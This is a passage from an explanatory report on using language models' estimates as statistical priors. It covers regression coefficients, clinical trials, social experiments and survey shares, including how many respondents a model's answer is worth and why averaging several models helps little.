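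The table shows the root-mean-square prediction error, in standard deviations of the outcome, with 20 cases. The priors came from Claude Opus 4.7 for the first three datasets and from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model, for New York.

| Dataset | Default prior | Best prior centred on zero | Language model's prior | Change from the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices, partly simulated | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
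| California house prices, real | 2.193 | 1.726 | 2.162 | +25% |
| Diabetes progression | 0.972 | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
| New York house sales | 1.125 | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |

In the diabetes row, the language model's prior reduced the error by 13% compared with the default prior, but by only 0.8% compared with a prior centred on zero with a width chosen from the data. The smaller reduction could be due to chance. Most of the apparent benefit came from pulling the coefficients towards modest values, which requires no knowledge of diabetes. Capstick and colleagues used the same diabetes data and compared their priors with the default, so some of their gains probably have the same explanation.

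The errors at different sample sizes also give a rough estimate of how much extra data a prior is worth. For diabetes, the best zero-centred prior had an error of 0.852 with 20 patients and 0.802 with 35. If its error fell in a straight line between those points, it would need about 22 patients to reach 0.846, the error of the language model's prior with 20. The model's knowledge was therefore worth about two extra patients. The same calculation for New York gives seven or eight extra sales. Both figures are probably slightly too high, because errors fall fastest at the smallest samples.

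For the real California data, a few extreme cases dominate the average error. When Zou and Liu left out test cases far outside the range of the training cases, the language model's prior had the lowest error, 0.686, compared with 0.705 for the best alternative. The choice of prior therefore depends on whether an analyst cares more about typical cases or about avoiding occasional huge errors.

### Hidden names, new sales and shuffled descriptions

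The diabetes and California datasets appear in hundreds of tutorials, often with the regression results, so a model may have memorized the coefficients. Zou and Liu used several controls to find out what the models relied on.

First, the researchers hid the names of the factors and the subject of the data. Claude then returned the default prior every time, and Gemini gave means at or near zero on all 28 problems it was given. When a new prompt forbade zeros, Gemini nearly always made the first coefficient positive, the second negative and the third positive, regardless of the data, and got 52% of the signs right. Any useful information in the priors therefore came from the names, although this control cannot show whether the models were relying on memory or understanding.

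The model that supplied the prior could not have memorised the New York data, which cover 1,434 sales of small houses between 20 May and 30 June 2026, after its training cutoff. It could have read many analyses of earlier sales, which are a legitimate source of knowledge for a prior, provided the relationships have not changed. With 20 sales, the 5.8% reduction in error was the largest in the table. It shrank to 3.4% with 35 sales and 2.2% with 50, and had disappeared by 100. Even the better prediction was poor, since an error of about 1 is roughly what one would get by predicting the average price for every house.

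Next, they gave the New York columns neutral names and attached the true descriptions to the wrong columns. In all 20 shuffles, Gemini's coefficients followed the descriptions. Predictions were 10% worse with a prior from shuffled descriptions than with the default prior, so a mistake in a data dictionary can make Gemini's prior worse than the default.

When the columns kept their real names and only the descriptions were shuffled, Gemini's answers hardly changed on 17 of 28 problems, because the names were informative enough. In a dataset on the energy efficiency of buildings, where the columns are called X1 to X8, the answers followed the wrong descriptions, and the worst resulting prior raised the error by 53%. Survey files often have similarly uninformative column names, such as Q17b, so analysts should check the descriptions before sending them to a model.

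For the last control, Zou and Liu generated problems from known formulas, such as the pressure drop in a pipe, and described each setting to Gemini without giving the formula. Gemini got the sign of every relevant factor right and gave exactly zero to every irrelevant one, but it often got the sizes wrong. With 20 cases, its priors reduced the error by 5.4% and 7.2% on two of the three problems and made no difference on the third. Since these exact coefficients had never been published, Gemini must have inferred at least the signs.

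### An effect alone and an effect with the rest held fixed

Much of the models' error about effect sizes comes from estimating a different quantity from the one the regression estimates. Suppose a regression predicts blood pressure from weight and waist size, which have a correlation of 0.8. Blood pressure rises by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of weight when waist size stays fixed, and by 0.1 for each standard deviation of waist size when weight stays fixed. The regression estimates these two numbers, which are called adjusted effects.

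If someone compares heavier with lighter people and ignores waist size, the difference in blood pressure per unit of weight is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.38, because heavier people also tend to have bigger waists. The same comparison for waist size, ignoring weight, gives 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34. Both single-factor effects correctly describe the population, but a regression that used them as coefficients would count the overlap between weight and waist size twice. For a person one unit above average on both, it would predict blood pressure 0.72 above average, when the true figure is 0.40.

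Single-factor effects are easier to learn from text than adjusted effects. Many reports compare groups without adjusting for other factors, and the effect of weight alone has one value in a given population. An adjusted effect depends on the other factors in the regression, so the coefficient for weight changes if the analyst adds diet or drops waist size. A model's training text may therefore contain no estimate for the exact list of factors in the prompt.

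Zou and Liu found that the models' answers for diabetes correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with the single-factor effects, but only at 0.44 to 0.61 with the adjusted ones. In the partly simulated California data, the difference between the two kinds of effect accounted for about 95% or more of the models' squared error. The same confusion may explain why all three models tested by Riegler and colleagues predicted a much larger effect of age on heart disease than the regression showed. That regression also included the highest heart rate a patient reached, which falls with age and so accounts for part of age's effect.

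Asking more carefully did not help. When Zou and Liu told Gemini to hold the other factors fixed and gave it the correlations between all of them, its answers for California were still nearly all single-factor effects. In principle, an analyst can calculate the adjusted effects from the single-factor ones. With two factors that have a correlation r, the first adjusted effect is

(first single effect − r × second single effect)/(1 − r²).

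With 0.38 and 0.34, the formula gives exactly 0.3, but it magnifies errors. If a model answers 0.45 and 0.30, off by 0.07 and 0.04, the adjusted effects are 0.58 and −0.17 instead of the true 0.3 and 0.1. The conversion made predictions worse on all four datasets where the researchers tried it.

The model's unconverted answers were still useful. On the same datasets, centring the prior on single-factor effects calculated from the 20 training cases was 7% to 13% worse than centring it on those answers. A language model can thus supply rough knowledge of single-factor effects that a small sample is too noisy to provide. This knowledge works best as a prior when the factors overlap little.

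### Why more answers did not help

Rephrasing the prompt 100 times improves the centre of a prior only if the answers have different errors. In tests by Zou and Liu, the errors in the coefficients had average correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, whether the answers came from repeated calls, rewritten prompts or models from different companies. If two equally accurate sources have an error correlation of 0.92, averaging them reduces the error variance by only about 4%. Priors averaged from 20 Gemini answers were as far from the true coefficients as priors from one answer.

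They also tried the *AutoElicit* approach with 20 rewritten prompts and three answers to each. The combined prior was slightly closer to the truth for diabetes and slightly further from it for the California and New York data.

Part of the correlation arises because two models that answered zero for every coefficient would make identical errors, even without holding any particular false belief. The models also gave very coarse answers. Their 306 means for individual coefficients took only 28 different values, and 98% of the means were multiples of 0.05. Adding random amounts to undo the rounding barely changed the correlations, so rounding was not their main cause. On the California data, removing the error that came from single-factor effects reduced the correlations between different models from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78.

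These correlations come from a few datasets with 6 to 10 coefficients each. Only one of the models was a leading model, so the audit could not compare the errors of two leading models. Models can also differ in how much their priors harm predictions, even when their errors point the same way. For breast cancer diagnosis, the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.985, but with 20 cases, Claude's prior improved the prediction score by 11.5% and Gemini's made it 16% worse.

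The stated interval widths were no more dependable. Depending on the model and dataset, between 10% and 100% of the 95% intervals contained the true coefficient. Claude's intervals contained all ten true coefficients for diabetes but only four of ten for breast cancer. Overconfidence was less consistent here than for population figures, where Hobor and colleagues found coverage of 9% to 44%, but an analyst still couldn't tell in advance which intervals to trust.

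### Eighteen outside problems

To avoid picking favourable examples, Zou and Liu wrote down a rule for choosing datasets from public collections before they looked at any. An earlier version of their paper said they would lodge the rule with an outside registry, but they did not. The rule and its later extension produced 18 more regression problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite supplied all the priors.

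With 20 cases, the prior beat the best zero-centred or flat rival on six problems, by 1.7% to 7.4%. On eight problems the difference was small, from 1.2% better to 3.7% worse. On the other four, the prior raised the error by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four datasets, with increases of 14% and 57%, were simulated, and their descriptions do not match the way the numbers were generated, so knowledge about the subject could not have helped.

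Many of the 18 problems have nothing to do with people. The prior helped predict the strength of concrete, the energy efficiency of buildings and stock returns in Istanbul. On problems closer to human populations, it reduced the error by 2.8% for bicycle hire and made no clear difference for working hours in a health insurance dataset. For votes per head in US counties, it raised the error by 8.8% with 20 counties and by 15% with 50. These few cases are too mixed to show whether language models provide better priors for problems about people than for other problems.

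Using the data to set the width of the prior greatly reduced the largest increases in error. The 57% increase fell to 2%, and a 17.5% increase on an air-quality dataset fell to 4.3%. The robust mixture also worked well, and its error was at most 7.5% above that of the best option in every test. But a simple rule that accepted or rejected each prior outright accepted the harmful air-quality prior every time.

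One small model produced the results for New York, for the shuffled descriptions and for all 18 outside problems. A stronger model might give better coefficients, but the audit cannot show how much better.

### Whether a prior could save 66 patients

A good prior could be especially valuable in clinical trials, where each additional patient is expensive and may face some risk. *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (Arai, Selby and colleagues, 2025) used data on 468 prostate cancer patients at 125 sites, all from the control group of one trial. The researchers modelled how many adverse events, such as side effects, each patient had. In their model, each site has its own average rate, and two parameters describe how the rates vary between sites. They obtained priors for those two parameters from Llama 3.3 70B and MedGemma 27B, a medical model.

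The score was the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model assigned to the number of events in patients whose data were not used to fit it, so higher is better. The comparison prior, from an earlier analysis of trial data, scored −3.963. In the paper's table of results, five of the 12 combinations of model, prompt and randomness setting scored higher than this, one tied and six scored lower. This contradicts the paper's text, which reports that all the language models' priors beat the comparison prior.

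The best combination, from Llama, scored −3.842. Its prompt did not mention prostate cancer, so specific knowledge of the disease cannot explain its success. Arai and colleagues then varied the amount of training data used with this combination. With 80% of the training patients, it scored −4.093, while the comparison prior scored −4.103 with all of them. They concluded that the prior could reduce the number of patients needed by 66, from 328 to 262.

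A difference of 0.010 means that the model gave the observed counts about 1% more probability. Scores varied between repeated runs with a standard deviation of more than 0.1, so chance could easily produce a gap this small. The conclusion also requires testing the comparison prior on 80% of the patients, which the researchers never did, and it might have scored just as well. With Llama's prior, going from 80% to 100% of the patients did not improve the score, which suggests that the last 66 patients added little to these predictions under any reasonable prior.

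Even a clear gain here would not show that a trial could be smaller, because trials usually need enough patients to detect a difference between a treatment and a control group, and this study had only a control group. Researchers would have to show that a smaller trial with the prior detects real treatment effects as often as a full-sized one, without producing more false positives.

### Predicting social experiments

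Some of the strongest evidence on treatment effects comes from social science. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative US samples, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In such an experiment, randomly chosen participants might read a persuasive message while others do not, and the treatment effect is the difference in their average answers. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would answer in each condition, then subtracted one simulated average from the other to predict the effect.

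The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper from the same project. The correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted online before GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model was not just repeating results from its training data, although it could have learned from similar experiments.

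Subtracting one condition's result from the other's removes any error that is the same in both, as it did in the earlier example of nurses and care-home staff. Simulated respondents can therefore predict effects well even when they match real survey answers badly.

GPT-4 systematically overestimated the sizes of effects, which is possible even when the correlation is high. Suppose three messages really change opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points, and a model predicts 3, 6 and 12. The correlation is perfect, but the errors of 2, 4 and 8 points are twice as large as those from predicting no effect at all. If predictions are always a fixed multiple of the real effects, they are more accurate than predicting zero only when that multiple is less than two.

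An analyst can correct this by using past experiments to fit a line that converts predicted effects into estimates of the real ones. With a correlation of 0.85, the typical error remaining is √(1 − 0.85²), or 53%, of the standard deviation of the real effects. If that standard deviation were 5 points, the typical error would be 2.6 points. An experiment on a yes-or-no question with opinion about evenly split would need roughly 1,400 participants to be that precise.

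Comparing this with the 23 respondents that a model was worth on a survey share is misleading, because most effects are small and any sensible guess about them has a small error. In this example, always predicting the average effect would already be worth 400 participants. The prediction that uses the model's knowledge is worth about 3.6 times as many.

The health office could use such a prior to test a message about vaccination. Suppose the model predicts that the message will raise support by 8 points, but its past predictions have been twice the real effects. The corrected prior has a mean of 4 points and a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If an experiment with 100 people in each group finds a 12-point increase, with a standard error of 7 points, the prior gets 88% of the weight and the combined estimate is 5 points. Without the correction, the estimate would be 8.5 points. In a small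 experiment, the estimate therefore depends heavily on measuring the model's past errors accurately.

The office should also expect less accuracy when choosing between many similar messages. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this with 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many treatments at once. Across the 606 effects in these studies, the correlations were lower than in the survey experiments, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

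## How many survey respondents a model's answer is worth

The health office wants a single share, so none of the model's error cancels, as some of it could in a difference between two groups. In a preprint dated December 1, 2026, Bang and colleagues measured how large that error usually is. The figure of 23 respondents used in the earlier examples is their result for the best model on older surveys.

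Sixteen models without web access estimated what percentage of a population chose each answer to a survey question. Each prompt described the population and gave the question with its answer options. Eleven of the models were GPT and Claude models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and five were much smaller open models. The 961 older questions came from seven survey programmes, and many of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Another 250 questions came from polls in nine countries. Interviewing for these polls began between October 1 and November 6, 2026, after all sixteen models had finished training.

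### Worth by model and by region

On the older questions, the open models' answers were worth 6 to 8 respondents, GPT-6 Astra's 21 and Claude Fable 5.2's 23. On the new polls, the models' answers were worth 7 to 49. For a question with a 60/40 split, an answer worth 6 respondents is typically off by 20 percentage points, one worth 23 by 10 points, and one worth 49 by 7 points. The best model's answer to a new poll question was therefore about as accurate as the health office's 50 interviews.

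Some estimates that need no language model do surprisingly well. On the older questions, giving every option the same share was worth 4 respondents. The average real answer to other questions with the same options was worth 8. The real answer to the same question from another population, usually in a different country, was worth 10, more than any of the open models.

The table breaks the results down by source. Qwen3.8-27B was the best of the open models.

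| Source of the questions | Number of questions | Equal shares | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (US) | 21 | 7 | 19 | 56 | 345 |
| OpinionQA (US) | 160 | 3 | 12 | 38 | 79 |
| European Social Survey | 160 | 7 | 11 | 36 | 45 |
| ISSP (international) | 160 | 5 | 9 | 25 | 27 |
| Afrobarometer | 160 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 17 |
| Latinobarómetro | 160 | 6 | 7 | 17 | 17 |
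| GlobalOpinionQA (international) | 140 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| New polls, US | 149 | 5 | 11 | 44 | 54 |
| New polls, other countries | 101 | 7 | 10 | 27 | 44 |

An answer from Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on the General Social Survey but only 54 on US polls from after its training. Many books and articles quote the General Social Survey, so the model has probably memorised some of its results. However, the figure of 345 comes from just 21 questions, and GPT-6 Astra's results differ much less, at 56 and 44. Memorisation also doesn't explain which models did best, because their ranking was almost the same on the old and new questions.

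Geography explains much of the difference between 23 and 49. The new polls come mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model was more accurate. An analyst studying Kenya or Peru should give the best model a weight closer to 17 respondents than to 49. Models are also worth more on familiar questions. In a separate set of weekly US polls, the best model was worth 75 respondents on questions the pollster asked in more than one week and 28 on questions it asked only once.

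### One question in ten

Claude Fable 5.2's error varied widely across the older questions. On a quarter of them, its error was no larger than expected from a sample of 179 respondents, and on half it was no larger than expected from 59. But the tenth of the questions with the largest errors accounted for 51% of its total squared error.

Even so, a prior with the measured weight was well calibrated on average. Bang and colleagues treated each of the model's answers as if it came from 23 random people, and the resulting 95% intervals contained 96% of the published shares. In the tests by Hobor and colleagues, models stated their own 95% intervals, which usually missed the true value. The comparison slightly overstates how well the measured weight performs, because the 23 was estimated from the same questions, but it is still strong evidence for setting a prior's width from past errors.

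### Persona panels and direct estimates

Bang and colleagues had each of three models answer as sixteen different people and averaged the answers. Compared with asking for a percentage directly, simulating a panel this way lowered the worth of Claude Fable 5.2's answer from 23.2 to 22.0 respondents and GPT-6.1-sol's from 20.3 to 16.0. Only the small Qwen3.5-9B improved, from 7.0 to 7.5.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also supports asking models directly for the whole distribution of answers. It measures the distance between simulated and real answers to the General Social Survey, with zero meaning identical distributions. The distance was 0.011 to 0.023 when models gave a whole distribution and 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers.

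Asking one question per call instead of twenty raised the value of an answer from Claude Fable 5.2 from 23.2 to 26.5 respondents, and from Claude Opus 5.5 from 18.7 to 20.5. Neither of the two GPT models in this test improved.

### Why sixteen models are worth only 25 respondents

If the sixteen models made unrelated errors, their combined answer would be worth 207 respondents, the sum of their individual values. Bang and colleagues found that the best weighted average of all sixteen was worth 25, compared with 23 for Claude Fable 5.2 alone. On the new polls, the sum was 331, but the best weighted average was worth 50, compared with 49 for the best model. These gains are slightly overstated because the researchers chose the weights using the same questions on which they measured the gains.

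Adding a second model to a stronger one raised the number of respondents its answer was worth by a median of 2.7% across all 120 possible pairs. Averaging two runs of the same model raised it by 1% to 3%, so the typical second model was about as useful as asking the first one again. Pairing GPT and Claude models of similar strength raised it by 5% to 15%, because their errors had correlations of only 0.68 to 0.81.

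The overlap sets a limit on what any such average can achieve. Let Gᵢⱼ be the average product of the errors of models i and j, and let pᵢ be the weight on model i, with no negative weights and a total of one. The mean squared error of the weighted average is

Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ Gᵢⱼ.

Suppose every Gᵢⱼ is at least γ times the best model's mean squared error. The products pᵢpⱼ add up to one, so the average's mean squared error, which is the sum of pᵢpⱼGᵢⱼ, is also at least γ times the best model's. The average therefore can't be worth more than 1/γ times as many respondents as the best model. On the older surveys γ was 0.75, which gives a limit of 23.2/0.75, or 31 respondents. On the new polls γ was 0.86 and the limit was 57. Adding more models of the same strength, with the same overlap in their errors, would not raise these limits. Adding models that can search the web or that developers have trained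 on survey data might raise them, if those models make different errors.

Agreement between models is a poor sign of accuracy. The two strongest models had average squared distances from the truth of 0.028 and 0.031. If their errors were unrelated, the average squared distance between the two models would be the sum, 0.059, but it was only 0.011. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time.

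*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with six older models, 60 questions and 12 countries. All six models shared 58% of the error variance, and 65% of that shared part was the same in every country. Disagreement between the models gave some warning of errors above 10 points. In random pairs of one estimate with such an error and one without, the models disagreed more about the worse estimate 71% of the time. For differences between two countries, where the error shared across countries cancels, the figure was 87%.

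An analyst who has real answers from elsewhere can also correct that constant part easily. Zerhoudi calculated how far the models' average missed on each question in seven countries and subtracted this from the estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points. Subtracting the errors from unrelated questions made the estimates worse, so the gain depended on having real answers to the same question.

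Models also share errors outside opinion surveys. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studies Fermi problems, which ask for rough numerical estimates. On two of its question sets, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.83. Averaging 15 models left their bias unchanged on one set, although independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of almost four. Removing questions with suspected answer-key mistakes, which could also produce this pattern, made little difference.

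### Real answers in the prompt

The same survey often contains real answers to other questions, and these were much more useful than extra models. Bang and colleagues took 246 questions from five weekly reports of a US poll by The Economist and YouGov. Alone, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents on these questions, and twelve more models added only 1.5. Adding the real results of three other questions from the same report to the prompt raised Claude's worth to 38.5 respondents. Ten questions raised it to 45, and half the report, about 29 questions, raised it to 50. The figures with real results are averages over five random choices of questions, and individual choices of half the report gave between 46 and 54.

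Giving the model real answers helped substantially only when they came from the same survey as the question it was answering. In one comparison, Claude Fable 5.2's answer was worth 30 respondents when it was given no real answers, 31 when given 29 answers from other pollsters in the same week, 33 when given answers from the same pollster's previous report, and 54 when given answers from the same report. The other pollsters' answers would also have reflected recent news, so news accounts for little of the gain.

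Sampling error could explain part of the gain, but probably only a small part. If one week's sample contained too many Democrats, a model that saw half the results could match that tilt in the other half, which would bring it closer to the survey but not to the population. For a 60/40 question, however, the typical error fell from 8.9 to 6.7 points, while the sampling error of a poll with at least 1,381 respondents is at most about 1.3 points. A lasting bias in how the pollster selects people probably explains little of the gain either, because the previous week's report would have had the same bias, and seeing that report hardly helped.

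Much of the gain came from questions for which the prompt included another item from the same series, such as favourability ratings of several politicians. On these 61 questions, the value of Claude Fable 5.2's answers rose from 23 respondents to 125. On the other 185, the four models that gained most improved by 28% to 41%, and the rest by 2% to 19%. The office should therefore ask respondents about at least one occupation if it wants the model to estimate support for compulsory vaccination in several others.

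Putting the real answers in the prompt worked better than using them to adjust the model's output afterwards. In a test of both approaches, Claude Fable 5.2's answers were worth 54 respondents with the prompt, 38 with the best of several arithmetic corrections, and 34 with a machine-learning correction. The machine-learning method without any language model was worth only 9, so the real answers alone do not account for the higher figures.

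An earlier result for the same question is better still. For 44 questions that the weekly poll repeated, usually about 12 days later, the earlier result alone was worth 286 respondents, equivalent to a typical error of 2.9 points on a 60/40 question. Pooling it with any model's independent estimate raised its worth by at most 1%. When the prompt included the earlier result, Claude Fable 5.2's estimate was worth 390 respondents and differed from that result by less than a point on average. None of the other five models in this test improved on the earlier result by more than chance could explain.

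Old results lose value as opinion changes. General Social Survey results from 2016 and 2018 were worth 75 respondents as estimates for 2021 and 2022. Pooling them with a model's answers raised this to between 85 and 171, although the model may have benefited from memorised answers.

### The anchoring arithmetic for one subgroup

Surveys usually have a good overall result and poor results for small groups. Suppose the health office has learned from a large survey that 41% of all adults in the region support compulsory vaccination for nurses, and it also wants the figure for adults under 30. The model, asked about both in one call, answers 30% for all adults and 22% for those under 30. As in the earlier example of nurses and care-home staff, the office can apply the model's gap to the real result:

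41% + (22% − 30%) = 33%.

If the true share among adults under 30 is 35%, this anchored estimate is 2 points too low, while the model's direct answer was 13 points too low.

Bang and colleagues tested this on twenty groups in the weekly polls, defined by traits such as age, race, ideology and party. Using the overall result as the estimate for each group was worth 15 respondents from that group. Claude Fable 5.2's answers were worth 27 respondents when it was asked directly and 116 with the anchoring arithmetic. The earlier formula gives about the same 4.3-fold gain for an error correlation of 0.88. Across models, the correlation between the error for a group and the error for everyone ranged from 0.68 to 0.89.

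Putting the overall result in the prompt and asking for the group's share worked even better, making the answer worth 163 respondents. All eleven GPT and Claude models improved, and even the weakest went from 6 respondents to 36. In a second set of polls with results by party, however, the three smallest open models did worse when given the overall result than simply using that result as the estimate for each party.

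The model should estimate the group and the whole population in the same call, because separate calls make the errors in the two estimates less alike. In the polls with results by party, separate calls cut the anchored worth of Claude Fable 5.2 from 99 respondents to 65. The method also needs an accurate overall result. If that result came from the office's 50 interviews, their sampling error would reduce an anchored worth of 116 respondents to about 35.

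For broad groups, the overall result is hard to beat without real data in the prompt. Men and women, for example, differ little on most questions, so the overall result was worth 179 respondents for groups like these, compared with 34 for the best model's direct answer.

Statistical methods without a language model did much worse in these tests. A hierarchical model, which estimates each group partly from the others, was worth 16 respondents. With 25 real interviews in each group, the best method without a language model was worth 46, while Claude Fable 5.2 with the overall result was worth 186. But Bang and colleagues had access only to published tables, so they couldn't test multilevel regression and poststratification, the alternative most pollsters would choose, which needs individual answers.

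### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a survey's budget covers an average of 50 interviews per question. If 50 people answer every question, pooling their answers with Claude Fable 5.2's makes each estimate worth 50 + 31 = 81 respondents. These results might tempt a researcher to ask only half the questions instead and let the model fill in the rest.

Alternatively, 100 people could answer half the questions. Each of those estimates would be worth 131, but the estimates for the other half, with the real results in the prompt, would be worth about 50. Mean squared error is proportional to one divided by worth, so the overall worth is

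2/(1/131 + 1/50) = 72.

Asking every question worked best for all six models that Bang and colleagues tested, making a model's answer worth 63 to 81 respondents, compared with 30 to 72 otherwise. If the questionnaire is too long for that, the researcher should keep a varied selection of questions. For five of the six models, a simple rule reduced the squared error by 10% to 24% compared with random selection. It used only the questions' wording to choose ten per report that resembled as many of the others as possible. The questions in the prompt don't need large samples. With results from 100 people per question, Claude Fable 5.2's answer was still worth 50 respondents, compared with 54 with the full results.

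Bang and colleagues then froze their procedure and ran it once on the next two weekly reports, with 126 questions. The eleven GPT and Claude models were worth 12 to 33 respondents each and 34 together. Including half the survey in the prompt multiplied their worth by 1.5 to 2.5, and including the overall result multiplied their worth for subgroups by 3.7 to 9.8.

This replication makes it unlikely that the researchers tuned their method to a lucky set of questions, but it used the same poll a week or two later, and 73 of the 126 questions had appeared before. On the 53 new questions, putting half the survey in the prompt multiplied the worth of a model's answer by only 1.0 to 1.7. Results from eight other pollsters are better evidence that the benefit is general. On their surveys, the same technique raised the worth of an answer from 58 to 79 respondents for Claude Fable 5.2 and from 35 to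 54 for GPT-6.1-sol.

### Other ways to count

In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) instead start by asking how many simulated answers an analyst can use before the resulting interval becomes so narrow that it excludes the true value.

The method uses questions with known answers. For each possible number of simulated answers, it counts how often intervals built from that many answers miss the real result, then selects the largest number before the miss rate exceeds a limit. For 95% coverage, the limit is 2.5% because the real results also have sampling error, which can hide some misses. The experiments widen every interval by a factor of √2 to allow for the gap between the model and real people, and divide the selected number by two to compensate.

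Huang and colleagues compare the result to a call centre with a fixed number of people chosen at random from the population. Each call to the model reaches one of these people, so more calls add no information about the rest of the population.

On US opinion questions, GPT-4o's answer was worth about 58 respondents, the most of the eight models tested. When the task was to predict whether school students would answer mathematics questions correctly, no model's answer was worth more than about 20. Models that can solve the problems may be bad at reproducing students' mistakes.

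GPT-6 Astra was worth 38 respondents on questions from the same collection, but the two models' counts were measured differently, so they don't show that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, is better. Astra's count is for estimating an average score on a five-point scale, while Bang and colleagues estimate the share for each option. Bang and colleagues also use a cautious formula whose intervals are at least 1.5 times as wide as the usual ones. Since width shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, the number of answers can be at least 2.3 times as large before these wider intervals start to miss. With the usual formula, GPT-4o's count would probably have been 25 at most.

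Bang and colleagues applied a version of this measure with ordinary intervals to their own data. For the typical model, it gave 0.57 times the worth in respondents when the intervals had to cover 97.5% of the errors, and 1.02 times when they had to cover 95%. The models ranked in nearly the same order either way, but the number of respondents depends on how cautious the analyst wants to be.

In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) instead count how many people's data ordinary prediction algorithms need to match GPT-4's accuracy, by training them on larger and larger samples. They gave GPT-4 details about individual Americans, such as age, job, education and number of children, and asked it to predict one fact about each person. The data came from the 2021 wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which became public after GPT-4's training cutoff.

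One of the algorithms, a random forest, had to be trained on at least 590 people to match GPT-4 at predicting whether someone owned their home. It needed at least 41 for drinking and 17 for hourly wages. For smoking, there was no evidence that GPT-4 did better than an algorithm trained on a single person. These minimums are the lower ends of 95% confidence intervals, so the true numbers could be considerably higher.

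A count of 590 does not mean GPT-4 could replace 590 interviews in a survey of home ownership. An algorithm needs many examples to learn how dozens of traits relate to owning a home, but estimating the overall rate takes far fewer. Accurate predictions for individuals can even add up to a very poor estimate of the rate. For example, if 60% of people in every group own their homes, the best guess for each person is "owns", which implies a rate of 100%. An analyst therefore can't use Gao and colleagues' counts as the weight w in the pooling formula, and the same is true of *OpenEstimate*'s five samples.

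### Whether larger models will close the gap

In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) studied how accuracy grows with the computing power used for training. They tested 85 small models that differed in size and training compute but shared the same design and source of training text. On opinion questions from the World Values Survey, error fell steadily as compute rose a hundredfold, and compute explained 85% of the variation between models.

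They also tested 35 larger open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to see whether generally more capable models are better at simulating opinion. Scores on general benchmarks explained 60% of the variation in accuracy for Canada, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. The relationship was stronger for places whose big cities appeared more often in a sample of training text. Improving models' general abilities may therefore do little for the populations they already simulate least accurately.

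For Myanmar, Ziems and colleagues estimate that about 83 times as much compute could bring the error close to zero. They extend a straight line far beyond the data to get this estimate, and the line can't continue indefinitely because it would soon predict an error below zero. Part of the measured error is also sampling noise, since some survey groups had as few as 30 respondents. With four answer options and 30 respondents, a model that gave the exact population shares would still have an average error of about 0.05, compared with 0.48 for the best model on Myanmar.

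Predicting how individuals change looks harder. Given people's earlier answers in a long-running US study, the best model predicted their 2019 answers correctly 65% of the time. Ziems and colleagues estimate that another five percentage points would take over a thousand times more compute. All of these results are for base models without instruction tuning, so the results can't be used to predict how quickly products such as Claude and ChatGPT will improve.

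Bang and colleagues did measure such products, and found the same regional pattern. On the US questions in OpinionQA, an answer from Qwen3.8-27B is worth 12 respondents and one from Claude Fable 5.2 is worth 79. On Afrobarometer, the increase is only from 5 to 17.

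## Tests on new polls and elections, and the groups models misjudge

A model can't have memorised answers that people gave after its training ended, and an election adds a result that doesn't depend on interviews. Several teams have run such tests, and the models' errors ranged from about 2 percentage points to more than 30. A model can be nearly right about a whole population but badly wrong about the groups within it, which matters most to analysts who want a prior for a group they can barely afford to survey.

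### Digital twins of survey respondents

A digital twin is a language model that receives detailed information about one real person and answers as that person. It should do better than the simulated respondents described earlier, many of whom had only four traits. Smith and colleagues (2026) compared surveys of digital twins with high-quality opinion polls in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a study for Pew Research Center, which runs many such polls itself. They concluded that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

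The twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal, two patterns that Smith and colleagues describe in the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*. The second pattern is particularly bad for a prior. Suppose 80% of people agree with a statement, but 98% of twins do. If an analyst gives the twins the weight of only 20 respondents and then interviews 50 people, exactly 80% of whom agree, the estimate is still 85%.

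Earlier results for digital twins had looked better. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a project that built over 1,000 twins from interview transcripts and reported a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey. This means the twins matched people's answers 85% as often as people repeated their own. If people give the same answer 80% of the time when asked again, such a twin matches them 68% of the time.

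Across 19 preregistered studies, however, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* reports a correlation of only about 0.20 between the answers of digital twins and those of the people they copy. Accuracy can be high even when correlation is low. If 80% of people say yes, twins that always say yes are right 80% of the time but give no information about which people say no.

Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the outcome, tested a digital-twin system called THESEUS. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and 1.8 points on the generic ballot (which party people would vote for in Congress). On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Increasing the panel from 500 to 5,000 twins reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.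 Newer models, combinations of models and live news did not help either.

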